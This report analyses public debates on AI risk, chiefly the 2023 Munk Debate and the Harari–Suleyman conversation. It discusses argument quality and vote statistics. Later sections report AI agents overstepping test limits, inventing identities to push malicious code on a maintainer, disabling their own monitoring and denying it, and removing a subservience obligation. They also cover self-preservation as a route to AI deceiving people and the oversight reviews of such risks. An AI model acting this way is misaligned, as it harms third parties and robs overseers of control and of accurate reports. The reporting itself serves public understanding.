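# AI lab leaders in public debates with critics and public intellectuals

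## Who debated whom, and in what formats

In this report, AI lab leaders are the founders and senior executives, including chief scientists, of companies that build advanced AI models. Since 2023 they have debated critics and public intellectuals on stage about how dangerous the technology is and who should control it. Two of these debates are much better known than the rest.

On 22 June 2023, in Toronto, Yann LeCun of Meta and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued for it. The audience voted before and after the debate, and LeCun and Mitchell won with a 3% swing, according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023).

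On 11 September 2023, in London, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman took questions from Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist. The Economist's film of the event, *Mustafa Suleyman & Yuval Noah Harari* (2023), is labelled "full debate", but the event had no motion or vote.

### The setting in 2023

Both meetings followed the success of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Further training teaches it to answer questions.

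Rudyard Griffiths, who hosts the Munk Debates, interviewed all four Toronto speakers before they went on stage, and The Hub, a Canadian news site, published the transcripts. LeCun told Griffiths that ChatGPT had surprised the public far more than it surprised researchers, who had seen the underlying advances two or three years earlier. Bengio gave a similar account of the technical history, saying that the recent progress came from more computing power and data and hardly counted as scientific advance. But this progress had changed his mind about the danger.

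In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on technological risks, published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) summarises the letter as asking AI labs to pause immediately, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable but did not suggest how to verify it. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

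Three of the six speakers had signed this demand. *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Munk Debates' listing for the Toronto event, credited Tegmark with leading the effort alongside Elon Musk. The Future of Life Institute listed Bengio and Harari among the signatories.

The Statement on AI Risk, hosted by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, came out on 30 May 2023, about three weeks before the Toronto debate. Its single sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, including Bengio, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

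None of those three chief executives had signed the March letter. The Statement was probably easier to sign, since it proposes no particular measure and commits no company to anything. Tegmark still found the executives' signatures "extremely encouraging", because he thought society had been far too dismissive of the risk. Some newspapers suspected that the executives had signed for publicity, or to shape regulation in their companies' favour. Mitchell was similarly suspicious of extinction talk in general, and told Griffiths it was "great marketing" for a company to say that its AI could destroy humanity.

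### The speakers, then and now

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In 2023 he was vice-president and chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. He left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, where he is executive chairman, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

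LeCun left Meta partly because it decided to concentrate on large language models, Kahn reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026). LeCun thinks such models will never reach human-level intelligence. His new company works on "world models", which learn from video to predict what will happen next and what an action will cause. That gives him a commercial reason to criticize the rival approach, though he was already saying in 2023, as a Meta executive, that language models lacked essential components. His view of the danger has not changed much either. In October 2026 he still had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

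Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the London lab that Google later bought. When he met Harari, he was co-founder and chief executive of Inflection AI and had just published *The Coming Wave*, a book about the risks of AI and synthetic biology. He now leads model development as chief executive of Microsoft AI. In September 2026 he published a code of conduct for that work and called on the top labs to disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties, as Herrera reported in *Microsoft AI chief* (2026). He was blunter at the start of December, when The News International quoted him in *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026): "if we can't align it we should not build it."

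Harari is the author of *Sapiens* and other bestsellers. In 2023 he taught history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and, with his husband Itzik Yahav, ran Sapienship, a company they founded to draw public attention to global problems. He still had his university post when he spoke at Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*. The World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) also lists him as a Distinguished Research Fellow of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. He does not claim technical expertise, and in London he said he could not judge how likely Suleyman's forecasts were and was responding to them as a historian.

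In 2023, Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder and scientific director of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design AI systems that are safe from the start. Tegmark is a professor at MIT and was president of the Future of Life Institute at the time of the debate. Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, where she studies AI and complex systems. She wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*.

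### What the terms mean

An existential threat is a danger that could end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. Griffiths told Mitchell that the organisers had deliberately set the bar that high. Mitchell could therefore oppose the motion and still say that she expected AI to magnify disinformation and bias, and perhaps to disrupt economies, because she considered none of these harms existential.

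Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but speakers define it differently. Hassabis sets one of the stricter tests, requiring a system to have every cognitive ability that humans have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. In January 2026 he put the chance of reaching that within the decade at 50%. Altman has said that AI is already starting to move past AGI towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Kahn reports both views, which surely differ partly because the two men define AGI differently. Suleyman largely avoided this problem in London by talking about "artificial capable intelligence", which he judges by what a system can get done.

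Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. Bengio briefly explained to Griffiths why this might be hard. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, so self-preservation becomes a useful step towards that goal. A system trying to preserve itself then has a reason to control its surroundings, including people, whom it might need to please or fool. People are also bad at writing down exactly what they want, and a capable system can turn a small mismatch between the instruction and the intention into a large one.

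Solving alignment would not remove every danger. Tegmark pointed out that a perfectly obedient superintelligence would still be deadly if its owner wanted to kill as many people as possible. Suleyman prefers the term "containment", which also covers such misuse because it means both keeping a powerful technology under human control and limiting its spread.

### Lab leaders on both sides of the question

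In the Toronto debate, LeCun's partner was an academic who thought the companies and the press were overselling AI, so these meetings did not always pit optimists from industry against pessimists from the universities.

LeCun and Mitchell also had different reasons. LeCun expected people to eventually build machines with superhuman intelligence and make them safe through long engineering work, as they had with jet engines. Mitchell saw no evidence that AI would soon become capable and autonomous enough to replace people. Despite his "zero concerns", LeCun told Griffiths that systems like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe". He said he wasn't worried because he expected better designs to replace them within five years.

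Suleyman is even harder to classify. In the transcript published by VoiceTube, a language-learning site, he listed autonomy and self-improvement as dangerous capabilities, asked for licences and independent oversight for companies that want to experiment with them, and accepted that caution would mean giving up some benefits for a while. Harari called AI's positive potential enormous and said he did not think humanity was doomed. They disagreed mainly about whether containment could work and whether AI was a tool or closer to an agent.

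Three years later, Suleyman still fits neither camp. In September 2026, Herrera asked him about an estimate by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, that AI has a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity. Suleyman called this "not really a helpful frame", but in the same interview he warned against creating something that people can't control. The lab leaders have also criticized one another. According to the headline of Forlini's article, LeCun called Amodei "deluded".

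### Four formats

The formats differ in who chooses the question, who can insist on an answer, and what is left to check afterwards.

| Date | Host | Lab leader | Critic | Format | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | US Senate subcommittee, Washington | Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Gary Marcus | Hearing under oath | What rules does AI need? |
| 22 June 2023 | Munk Debates, Toronto | Yann LeCun (Meta), with Melanie Mitchell | Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio | Motion, two teams, vote | Does AI research and development pose an existential threat? |
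| 11 September 2023 | The Economist, London | Mustafa Suleyman (Inflection AI) | Yuval Noah Harari | Moderated conversation | What does the AI revolution mean for our future? |
| January 2026 | World Economic Forum, Davos | Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | None | Moderated conversation | What happens after AGI arrives? |

In a debate on a motion, the host writes the question and the speakers must defend a yes or a no. Opponents can attack a weak answer directly, and the moderator can return to it. At the Munk Debates, which the Canadian philanthropist Peter Munk and Griffiths started in 2008, the audience also votes before and after the debate. The side that gains share between the two votes wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

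Only the format with an audience vote produces a numerical result, but the count can be wrong. After a 2018 debate on populism, the organisers announced that Steve Bannon had swayed the audience, then corrected the result the next day to no net change. The pre-debate interviews that Griffiths recorded are good evidence of what each speaker believed and planned to argue, but no opponent was there to object.

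A moderated conversation depends much more on the moderator. In London, Minton Beddoes chose the questions and took the risks roughly in order of severity, starting with jobs. She also did much of the challenging herself. When she asked Suleyman to describe the world of 2028 and he talked about the progress of AI models, she asked again, wanting to know what her own life would be like. Harari could challenge Suleyman too, but he had no side to defend, and both men were free to agree.

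Moderators differ in how hard they press. Minton Beddoes told the audience in her introduction that she and Suleyman both sat on the board of The Economist. At Davos in January 2026 she chaired the conversation between Hassabis and Amodei, which the World Economic Forum released as a podcast, and compared it to chairing the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. With no critic on stage, any objection from outside the industry had to come from her. Such conversations are filmed and often transcribed, and viewers decide for themselves who argued better.

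On a panel, the host usually sets a broad theme and the moderator divides the time among several speakers. Panels include more points of view than two-person conversations, but a lab leader may get only a few minutes and can leave awkward questions to other speakers. The recording is often the only record, and it may contain few direct exchanges between the people who disagree most.

In a hearing, lawmakers control the discussion. When Altman testified in May 2023 beside Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, the senators chose the subject and took turns asking questions. Each senator had a few minutes, which makes it hard to follow up on a vague answer, and witnesses respond to the committee more than to one another. Their answers carry a legal weight that remarks on a stage lack, because knowingly making a false statement of material fact under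 oath is a crime. The oath constrains forecasts and opinions much less. Hearings also leave the best written record of the four formats, because witnesses submit written testimony, senators can send further questions afterwards, and the committee can publish the answers with the transcript.

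## The Munk Debate of June 2023: a motion, two teams and a vote

The motion in Toronto was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Tegmark opened for it, LeCun replied, Bengio spoke third and Mitchell fourth. Each had six minutes and later a short rebuttal. The four then argued freely for about 40 minutes, with Griffiths moderating, and gave closing statements.

The two main guides to what they argued are Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the stage recording, and Griffiths's earlier interviews in The Hub (2023). The summary follows the argument well enough but sometimes leaves unclear who was talking. The interviews are better for exact words.

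### The case for the motion

Tegmark began on stage with the "blast radius" of technology. The damage a few people can do has grown as weapons advanced from thrown rocks to bombs to nuclear weapons, and he expected superhuman AI to continue the trend. He then described the same three routes to disaster he had given Griffiths.

In the rogue AI scenario, a system pursues a goal that conflicts with human goals and destroys people as a side effect, much as people drove species extinct by clearing rainforest for money. In the malicious use scenario, the AI obeys an owner who wants to kill people. In the last scenario, competition displaces people even if nobody makes a mistake or intends to kill. Companies, armies and governments that keep humans in charge or as workers lose to those that use AI instead, until people have no control and no economic use. Tegmark told Griffiths that this was the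 most obvious route, though people rarely discussed it.

All three routes depend on AI becoming far more capable than people, so Tegmark's case needed a forecast as well.

On stage, Bengio argued that the brain is a biological machine and that there is no scientific reason people couldn't build another machine as smart. He thought superhuman AI might take from a few years to a few decades. He said computers would also have an advantage over brains, because they can take in far more data and share what they learn almost instantly.

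In the interview he explained why he had changed his mind. He thought GPT-4 already had something like human intuition but lacked deliberation, the ability to examine a thought before acting on it, and he knew that many researchers were working on that. He also felt he should have thought earlier about what it means to build tools that may become more powerful than their makers. He said even a 20-year wait would worry him, since governments had spent decades doing little about climate change. This argument is stronger than one based on a confident timetable because it doesn't depend on such tools arriving soon.

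In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Karl von Wendt (2023) listed Bengio as giving a 10 to 50% probability of existential catastrophe. Bengio corrected this in the comments, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI and that he got it from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety.

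Before the debate, Tegmark relayed a bolder forecast to Griffiths, saying that many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years or even one. They were wrong, because Tegmark's own standard was AI that does every job better than people, and no AI does that even in December 2026.

### The case against

LeCun built his case on a comparison with jet engines, telling Griffiths that asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. On stage he described starting with a system about as smart as a mouse, checking that it behaves, and only then building a smarter one. He preferred a design he called "objective-driven AI", in which a system chooses its actions to meet set objectives within built-in safety constraints. He said engineers could also build in emotions such as empathy. He had admitted in the interview that nobody had built such a system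 yet, "so we don't know if it works".

He also addressed the risk of rogue AI, arguing that humans want to dominate because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, whereas orangutans are intelligent and have no such desire. He concluded that engineers could build machines that are smarter than people and still subservient. He then argued that good people outnumber malicious users, have more funding and will have more powerful AI. His example was social media, where companies already use AI to take down hate speech and terrorist propaganda.

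LeCun told Griffiths that if AI can't be made safe, "we're just not going to build it." He pointed to nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which people seriously considered in the 1950s and abandoned as too dangerous.

Mitchell thought the whole threat was speculation. On stage she attacked the idea that an AI could be smarter than people in every way but misunderstand a request to fix climate change and get rid of humanity to do it. She argued that a machine that smart would understand why people wanted the climate fixed, and that it would be unreasonable to give unchecked power to a machine without that common sense. She took terrorists more seriously, telling Griffiths that misuse was the only plausible scenario. But information about making weapons is already online, and she thought society had enough layers of protection to stop an attack from ending humanity.

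She also reminded the audience that people had predicted dangerous superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 1960s. She thought repeating the prediction drew attention away from disinformation, bias and other present harms, and could deprive people of AI's benefits.

Mitchell gave her most concrete evidence in the interview. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker. Mitchell found that a person had suggested using a worker and typed everything in, and that GPT-4 couldn't access the web. Her correction was useful, but it is little evidence about today's AI, because companies now give agents internet access and some agents have escaped their test environments.

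### Where the arguments met

Tegmark responded to the turbojet comparison by saying that gradual refinement may work for less powerful technologies but not for superhuman intelligence. Engineers could learn from failed jet engines because many engineers survived the failures. LeCun replied that nobody would switch on a superintelligence overnight, so there would be time to find the faults in weaker systems. Finding those faults helps only if stronger systems have similar ones.

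LeCun's example of orangutans doesn't rebut Bengio's argument about self-preservation, which doesn't depend on machines wanting to dominate. To rebut it, LeCun would need to show that engineers can specify objectives and constraints well enough to stop a system from protecting itself in ways that harm people, but he had only an untested design. Bengio had little direct evidence either. On the podcast MLST, Tim Scarfe and David Foster complained that he had not shown that machines would develop a drive for self-preservation.

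Mitchell's point about common sense rebuts the fear of an AI that misunderstands people, but not the fear of one that understands them and has other goals. Her opponents came close to saying so when they argued that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse, and that more intelligence would not have made people care about mammoths.

LeCun's social media example only weakly supports his claim about defenders. If a filter misses a violent post, the company can remove it an hour later. A defender who fails to stop an engineered pathogen may not get a second chance, however good their AI is.

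The con side responded to the fear that AI would outcompete people by arguing that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing control of their lives. They also doubted that companies using AI would always do better. The pro side answered that people could move to mental work when machines replaced physical labor, but superhuman AI would leave them no other kind of work to move to. This was one of the better exchanges, though neither side had much evidence.

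The speakers also disagreed about how large a risk has to be before it counts as a threat, so someone who put the risk at one in a million could have voted either way. *Munk Debate on AI*, another LessWrong post, quotes Tegmark as saying "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent" and LeCun as calling the risk "negligible". LeCun compared it to an asteroid strike, and Mitchell declined to give a number.

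Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sided with Tegmark and Bengio, listed five ways in which the teams talked past each other:

- **Whether to count the solution.** LeCun saw no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while his opponents wanted people to admit the risk so that they would solve it. An observer may consider fires spreading through a city a minor problem, but the fire chief can't.
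- **Dates and language models.** The motion mentioned neither. If astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit Earth in 2123, Byrnes wrote, nobody would quibble over the word "threat".
- **Mood.** Both teams chose arguments partly for the impression they gave.
- **Policy.** Whether a danger exists is a different question from what governments should do about it.
- **Priorities.** Saying that extinction distracts from present harms assumes that the risk of extinction is small, which was the question under debate.

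Byrnes is right, especially about the last point. Mitchell's argument about distraction could persuade only someone who already agreed with her about the risk.

### The vote

At the start, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against. In answer to a separate question, 92% said they might change their minds.

The audience voted by phone, but the system failed at the end. Griffiths asked for a show of hands and, seeing no clear winner, called it a draw for now. Von Wendt counted the hands visible behind the stage and found they were almost tied. The organisers then emailed a ballot to everyone who had bought a ticket.

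Von Wendt first reported a final vote of 61% to 39%, which he had found at the end of the video. A commenter later posted the updated tally from the debate's website, 64% to 36%. Munk Debates now lists the swing as 3%, while Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, published a week after the event, gives 4%. Rounding could explain the difference. For example, a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% would appear as 67% and 64%, three points apart, but the actual fall of 3.8 points rounds to four.

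### How much can a three-point swing show?

If the two votes were independent random samples of n people each, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of [(0.67 × 0.33 + 0.64 × 0.36) / n]. The swing must be at least 1.96 standard errors to pass the usual 95% test, so a swing of 0.03 would need about 1,900 votes each time. The organisers have not published the number of votes.

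Many of the same people presumably voted both times, so the two votes were not independent samples, and this can make a small swing easier to detect. If 8% of voters moved to the con side and 5% moved the other way, about 560 people voting twice would be enough to detect the swing. If 3% moved to the con side and nobody moved back, about 130 would be enough. The published shares fit both cases. They would also fit if a fifth of voters had moved to the con side and nearly as many had moved to the pro side.

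More votes would not correct for the people who didn't reply. If nobody had changed their mind, but half of the con voters and only 44% of the pro voters had answered the email, the result would have been 64% to 36%.

Starting at 67% probably also handicapped the pro side. If both teams had been equally persuasive and each had won over 9% of the other's supporters, the pro side would have lost about three points because it had more supporters to lose. The economist Bryan Caplan describes the extreme case in *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results*, where a speaker whose position has no support at the start cannot lose. *Winning a Debate* offers some evidence from an analysis of 88 debates in the Intelligence Squared series. The side for the motion started with at least 60% in seven of them, and it lost six of those seven. This is a small sample, and the analysis found no such pattern when the side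 against the motion started far ahead.

The Soho Forum, another debate series, counts only people who vote both before and after a debate. Its director, Gene Epstein, writes in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that he still regards any margin under 5% as a dead heat. By that standard the Toronto debate was a dead heat, as were 13 of the other 32 Munk Debates with a result between 2008 and November 2026. The median swing was six points. The largest swing, 28 points, occurred twice, most recently in the November 2026 debate on whether liberalism has failed America.

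The organisers have corrected two of these counts. In the 2018 Bannon debate, they mistakenly read out the answers to the question about being open to persuasion, according to Munk Debates' *The Rise of Populism Debate* (2018). Griffiths told HuffPost Canada (2018) that it was their first time using real-time electronic voting and blamed confusion behind the scenes. They also corrected the result of the 2019 debate on China to a two-point win for the con side.

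The Toronto vote is decent evidence that most of those who replied still saw AI as an existential threat after hearing LeCun and Mitchell. It isn't enough to establish that the two persuaded more people than they lost to the other side.

### How people judged the speakers

Von Wendt called himself "heavily biased" and said he had not expected to change his mind. He thought LeCun and Mitchell had far weaker arguments but came across quite convincingly, and his opinion of LeCun improved. He suspected that Mitchell's flat dismissal had made LeCun look like the moderate on stage, but called this speculation.

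Some of his readers disagreed strongly. One, who called LessWrong an echo chamber, thought that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and that Tegmark had attacked straw men. The same reader still moved towards Bengio's position, mostly because the con side's arguments were already familiar.

Scarfe and Foster, who are sceptics, agreed with Mitchell and criticised the other three. They wanted LeCun to say more about what current systems couldn't do and why people shouldn't fear superintelligence in the near future.

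### LeCun's bet on language models

In June 2023, LeCun predicted that the language models of the time would be replaced within five years, and so far the evidence is against him. He expected their replacements to be more controllable and perhaps able to reason and plan. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) still describes large language models as the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. The leading systems of December 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are also large language models. They can reason and plan, which LeCun had expected to require a replacement.

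Yann LeCun has not given up the underlying idea. In Seoul in October 2026 he said the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand the physical world, as IT之家 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He granted that language models are excellent at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours and nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He may be right about that limit and still lose the bet, because language models can remain dominant without learning to drive.

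Losing would also damage his case in the debate, which relied on a better design replacing models he considered unsafe. If companies keep scaling up language models instead, his own argument is a reason to worry.

### Would the labs refuse to build it?

An event in 2026 partly tested LeCun's promise that people won't build unsafe AI. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

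This supports LeCun to some extent, since a company under heavy commercial pressure held back a product for safety reasons. But OpenAI found the problem by testing a finished system, and such a system can endanger a lab before any customer uses it. LeCun expected sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments for running software, to contain early systems. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes after AI agents went rogue in 2026. This engineering explanation means that the safeguard he was counting on had failed.

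His promise also assumes that developers can tell when a system is unsafe. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but more because the models weren't capable enough than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, the risk could rise as the models improve, and the developers might not notice in time to stop.

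## Harari and Suleyman at The Economist, September 2023: a moderated conversation

In London, Harari and Suleyman answered Zanny Minton Beddoes's questions rather than debating a motion. She introduced them as having "two very different perspectives". The subtitles on VoiceTube cover the whole exchange but don't name the speakers, though it is nearly always clear from context who is talking.

### The world of 2028

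Suleyman expected the leading companies to train models more than 1,000 times larger than GPT-4 within five years. He said new abilities tended to appear with each tenfold increase in computing power. The next, he said, would be planning, where a model would carry out a sequence of actions over time instead of producing text in one go.

Suleyman proposed measuring this with a "modern Turing test". Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. In Suleyman's version, an AI gets $100,000 and three months to invent a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate the price and sell the result. He thought it quite likely that an AI could do most of this by itself by 2028. Earlier that month, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, he had called it plausible within two years if a person helped with steps such as registering the company.

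Harari accepted the forecast and said it meant "the end of human-dominated history". He reasoned that earlier technologies could neither make decisions nor create ideas. For example, President Truman decided to bomb Hiroshima, and a printing press only copies what somebody wrote. Harari thought control was passing to a non-human intelligence, though he wasn't predicting human extinction.

That goes far beyond what Suleyman had described. An AI could run a small business and still work for an owner who can switch it off. To argue that an AI that makes decisions would also hold power, Harari needed to show that people might lose the ability to overrule it.

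### Tool or agent

Suleyman said that AI models were not autonomous by default and that engineers chose which abilities to build and how to constrain them. He warned against imagining that the software had intentions.

Harari compared AI to a fleet of alien spaceships due in five years. He said the aliens might be nice and cure cancer, but nobody could be sure. Minton Beddoes pointed out that the creator of the aliens was sitting next to him. Suleyman found the comparison unhelpful, because aliens have agency by default and AI systems would be tools for narrow settings. Harari replied that AI, unlike an atom bomb, at least had the potential for agency, and asked how anyone could stop something more intelligent than themselves from developing agency.

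Suleyman's answer is hard to reconcile with his own forecast, because a system that spends three months building a business isn't a tool for a narrow setting. He did want limits on autonomy, meaning AI that sets its own goals and acts without human oversight, and on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites its own code or retrains itself. But he never explained how to distinguish a useful business agent from a dangerously autonomous one.

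On the podcast, Suleyman said that the immediate problem was people misusing AI and that AI running out of control was about a decade away. He added that "10 years" was only a rough label for the medium term, and that he still saw a "nontrivial" chance of an existential threat within that period. His company, Inflection, was not working on autonomy or self-improvement.

Less than three years later, in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked agents of this kind to solve a security puzzle in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

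In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

For the test, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. But agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had working instructions, and nobody had told them to deceive people. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in nine of its 43 runs.

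The agent may have thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test and found that the model often reasoned this way, but on invalid grounds. The simulation is a poor excuse, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

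OpenAI has had similar problems. In October 2026 it disclosed four cases of its agents misbehaving, which involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) covers earlier disclosed incidents, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". This casts some doubt on LeCun's claim in Toronto that engineers can keep AI subservient. Other agents weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and one then denied having done so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

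Suleyman was right that people would have to build autonomy deliberately, as companies then did, but he was too confident that they could choose what came with it. Harari was closer on agency, though his comparison to aliens fits the AISI case poorly, because the agent was trying to solve a puzzle that people had set. None of these incidents came near an existential threat, so they don't refute Suleyman's forecast for the decade. They do suggest that his forecast for 2028 is on course, because the AISI agents already planned over many steps, opened accounts and negotiated with strangers.

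### Jobs

Both men thought a world without jobs was unlikely in the next few decades. Suleyman saw no significant threat for 10 to 20 years and wouldn't guess about 30 to 50 years. He pointed out that people in his field had recently said AI would never be creative or show empathy, and had been wrong about both.

Harari worried more about the transition. Germany had three years of 25% unemployment before Hitler came to power, he said, so even a temporary shock could be disastrous. He also expected the new jobs to appear in different countries from the lost ones. California might need more engineers and yoga trainers while automation wiped out textile work in Guatemala and Pakistan.

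Suleyman replied that full employment was never the point of civilisation. He said that many people do exhausting work they dislike, and that governments could tax the new wealth and redistribute it. Harari could not imagine the US government taxing Californian companies to retrain textile workers in Pakistan. This was his best argument on jobs, and Suleyman did not answer it because Minton Beddoes moved on to politics.

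It is too early to judge either forecast. Suleyman's covers 10 to 20 years, which end in 2033 at the earliest. Testing Harari's requires comparing employment across countries, because jobs could grow in California and vanish in Pakistan without changing the world total much.

### Democracy as a conversation

Harari argued that democracy depends on particular information technologies and that new ones could undo it. He knew of no democracy covering a large country before the 19th century, because millions of people could not hold a conversation until newspapers, the telegraph and radio arrived. In an essay for The Economist earlier in 2023, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, he had written that AI's command of language had already given it access to the foundations of civilisation.

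In London, Harari compared bots that pass as people to counterfeit money. Forgers have always been able to make fake money, but strict laws stopped them from destroying trust in the currency. He wanted governments to ban fake people for the same reason.

Suleyman was more relaxed about new media in general. He thought people had adapted "incredibly well" to blogs and podcasts, which critics had feared would destroy trust in news. But he supported a ban on impersonation and wanted to keep AI out of election campaigns. The two also agreed that bots have no right to free speech.

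A ban like this seems sensible, but it may not achieve what Harari wanted. He said that Americans, Britons and Israelis were already losing the ability to talk to one another, and admitted he wasn't sure why. If they were losing that ability before convincing bots were common, banning the bots won't necessarily restore it. Minton Beddoes similarly said The Economist expected AI to have little short-term effect on elections, partly because trust was already so low.

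### The ten-point plan

Suleyman calls his answer to this "containment". In *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he told Axios that air travel shows containment can work, because extremely strict licensing has made aircraft "unbelievably safe".

*The Coming Wave* is much gloomier for most of its length. One chapter is called "Containment Is Not Possible", and a later one "Containment Must Be Possible". In an extract that Rowe published in *FROM THE PAGE* (2025), Suleyman says the makers of the atomic bomb could no more prevent a nuclear war than Henry Ford could prevent a car accident. The last chapter sets out a ten-step plan. When Minton Beddoes asked about the plan on stage, Suleyman covered roughly half of it.

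| Step | Proposal in the book | On stage in London |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical safety | Safety research on the scale of the Apollo programme | Partly: attack models before release to find their weaknesses |
| 2. Audits | Outside checks that safety measures work | Yes |
| 3. Choke points | Use scarce inputs such as chips to slow development | No, though he accepted slower progress |
| 4. Makers | Critics should help to build the technology | Only in defence of his own work |
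| 5. Businesses | Companies that combine profit with a social purpose | Partly: safety makes a better product |
| 6. Governments | States that build AI themselves and license developers | Licences only |
| 7. Alliances | An equivalent of the nuclear treaties | Partly: a scientific panel like the UN's climate panel |
| 8. Culture | Openness about failures | Yes: share accident data, as airlines do |
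| 9. Movements | Public pressure for containment | No |
| 10. Coherence | Steps that reinforce one another | No |

In *AI's Wave*, a review of the book for Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs found many of the proposals naive. They thought the Apollo comparison misleading because putting a man on the Moon was an engineering task, whereas AI safety is more like ending poverty. They also doubted that any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development everywhere.

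Minton Beddoes pointed to another gap by asking what would stop an angry teenager from using freely available AI to shut down the local hospital. Suleyman said there was no easy answer. Useful technologies get cheaper and spread, and he thought AI was bound to do so over the next few decades. He gave the example of desktop machines that make synthetic compounds, which anyone could buy for about $20,000 without oversight.

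His licences can therefore work only while a few large companies are the only ones able to build the most capable models. They provide time to build defences, which someone needs to do before free software gains the same abilities.

### Rival states and slow institutions

Harari thought humanity could probably contain AI if it united, but would find this almost impossible if it was divided and in an arms race. When Minton Beddoes asked whether a country should give up capabilities that its rivals keep, Suleyman said the West should stand by its values and refuse to join a race to the bottom. Harari agreed on working with a "coalition of the willing", and argued that a ban on bots that impersonate people would protect the countries that adopted it even if others did not.

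He was right about impersonation, but the argument doesn't apply to the capabilities Suleyman feared most. A self-improving AI that escapes control in a country outside the coalition can still harm people in the countries that joined.

Harari's most original argument drew on the 2008 financial crisis. In the years before it, banks packaged loans into collateralised debt obligations, which were so complicated that few people understood the risks. He said regulators left these products alone for that reason, and almost nobody saw the crash coming. He then imagined an AI that goes far beyond what Suleyman's business test requires. It invents financial products that no human can understand, makes billions and brings down the world economy, and no president or finance minister can work out what is happening.

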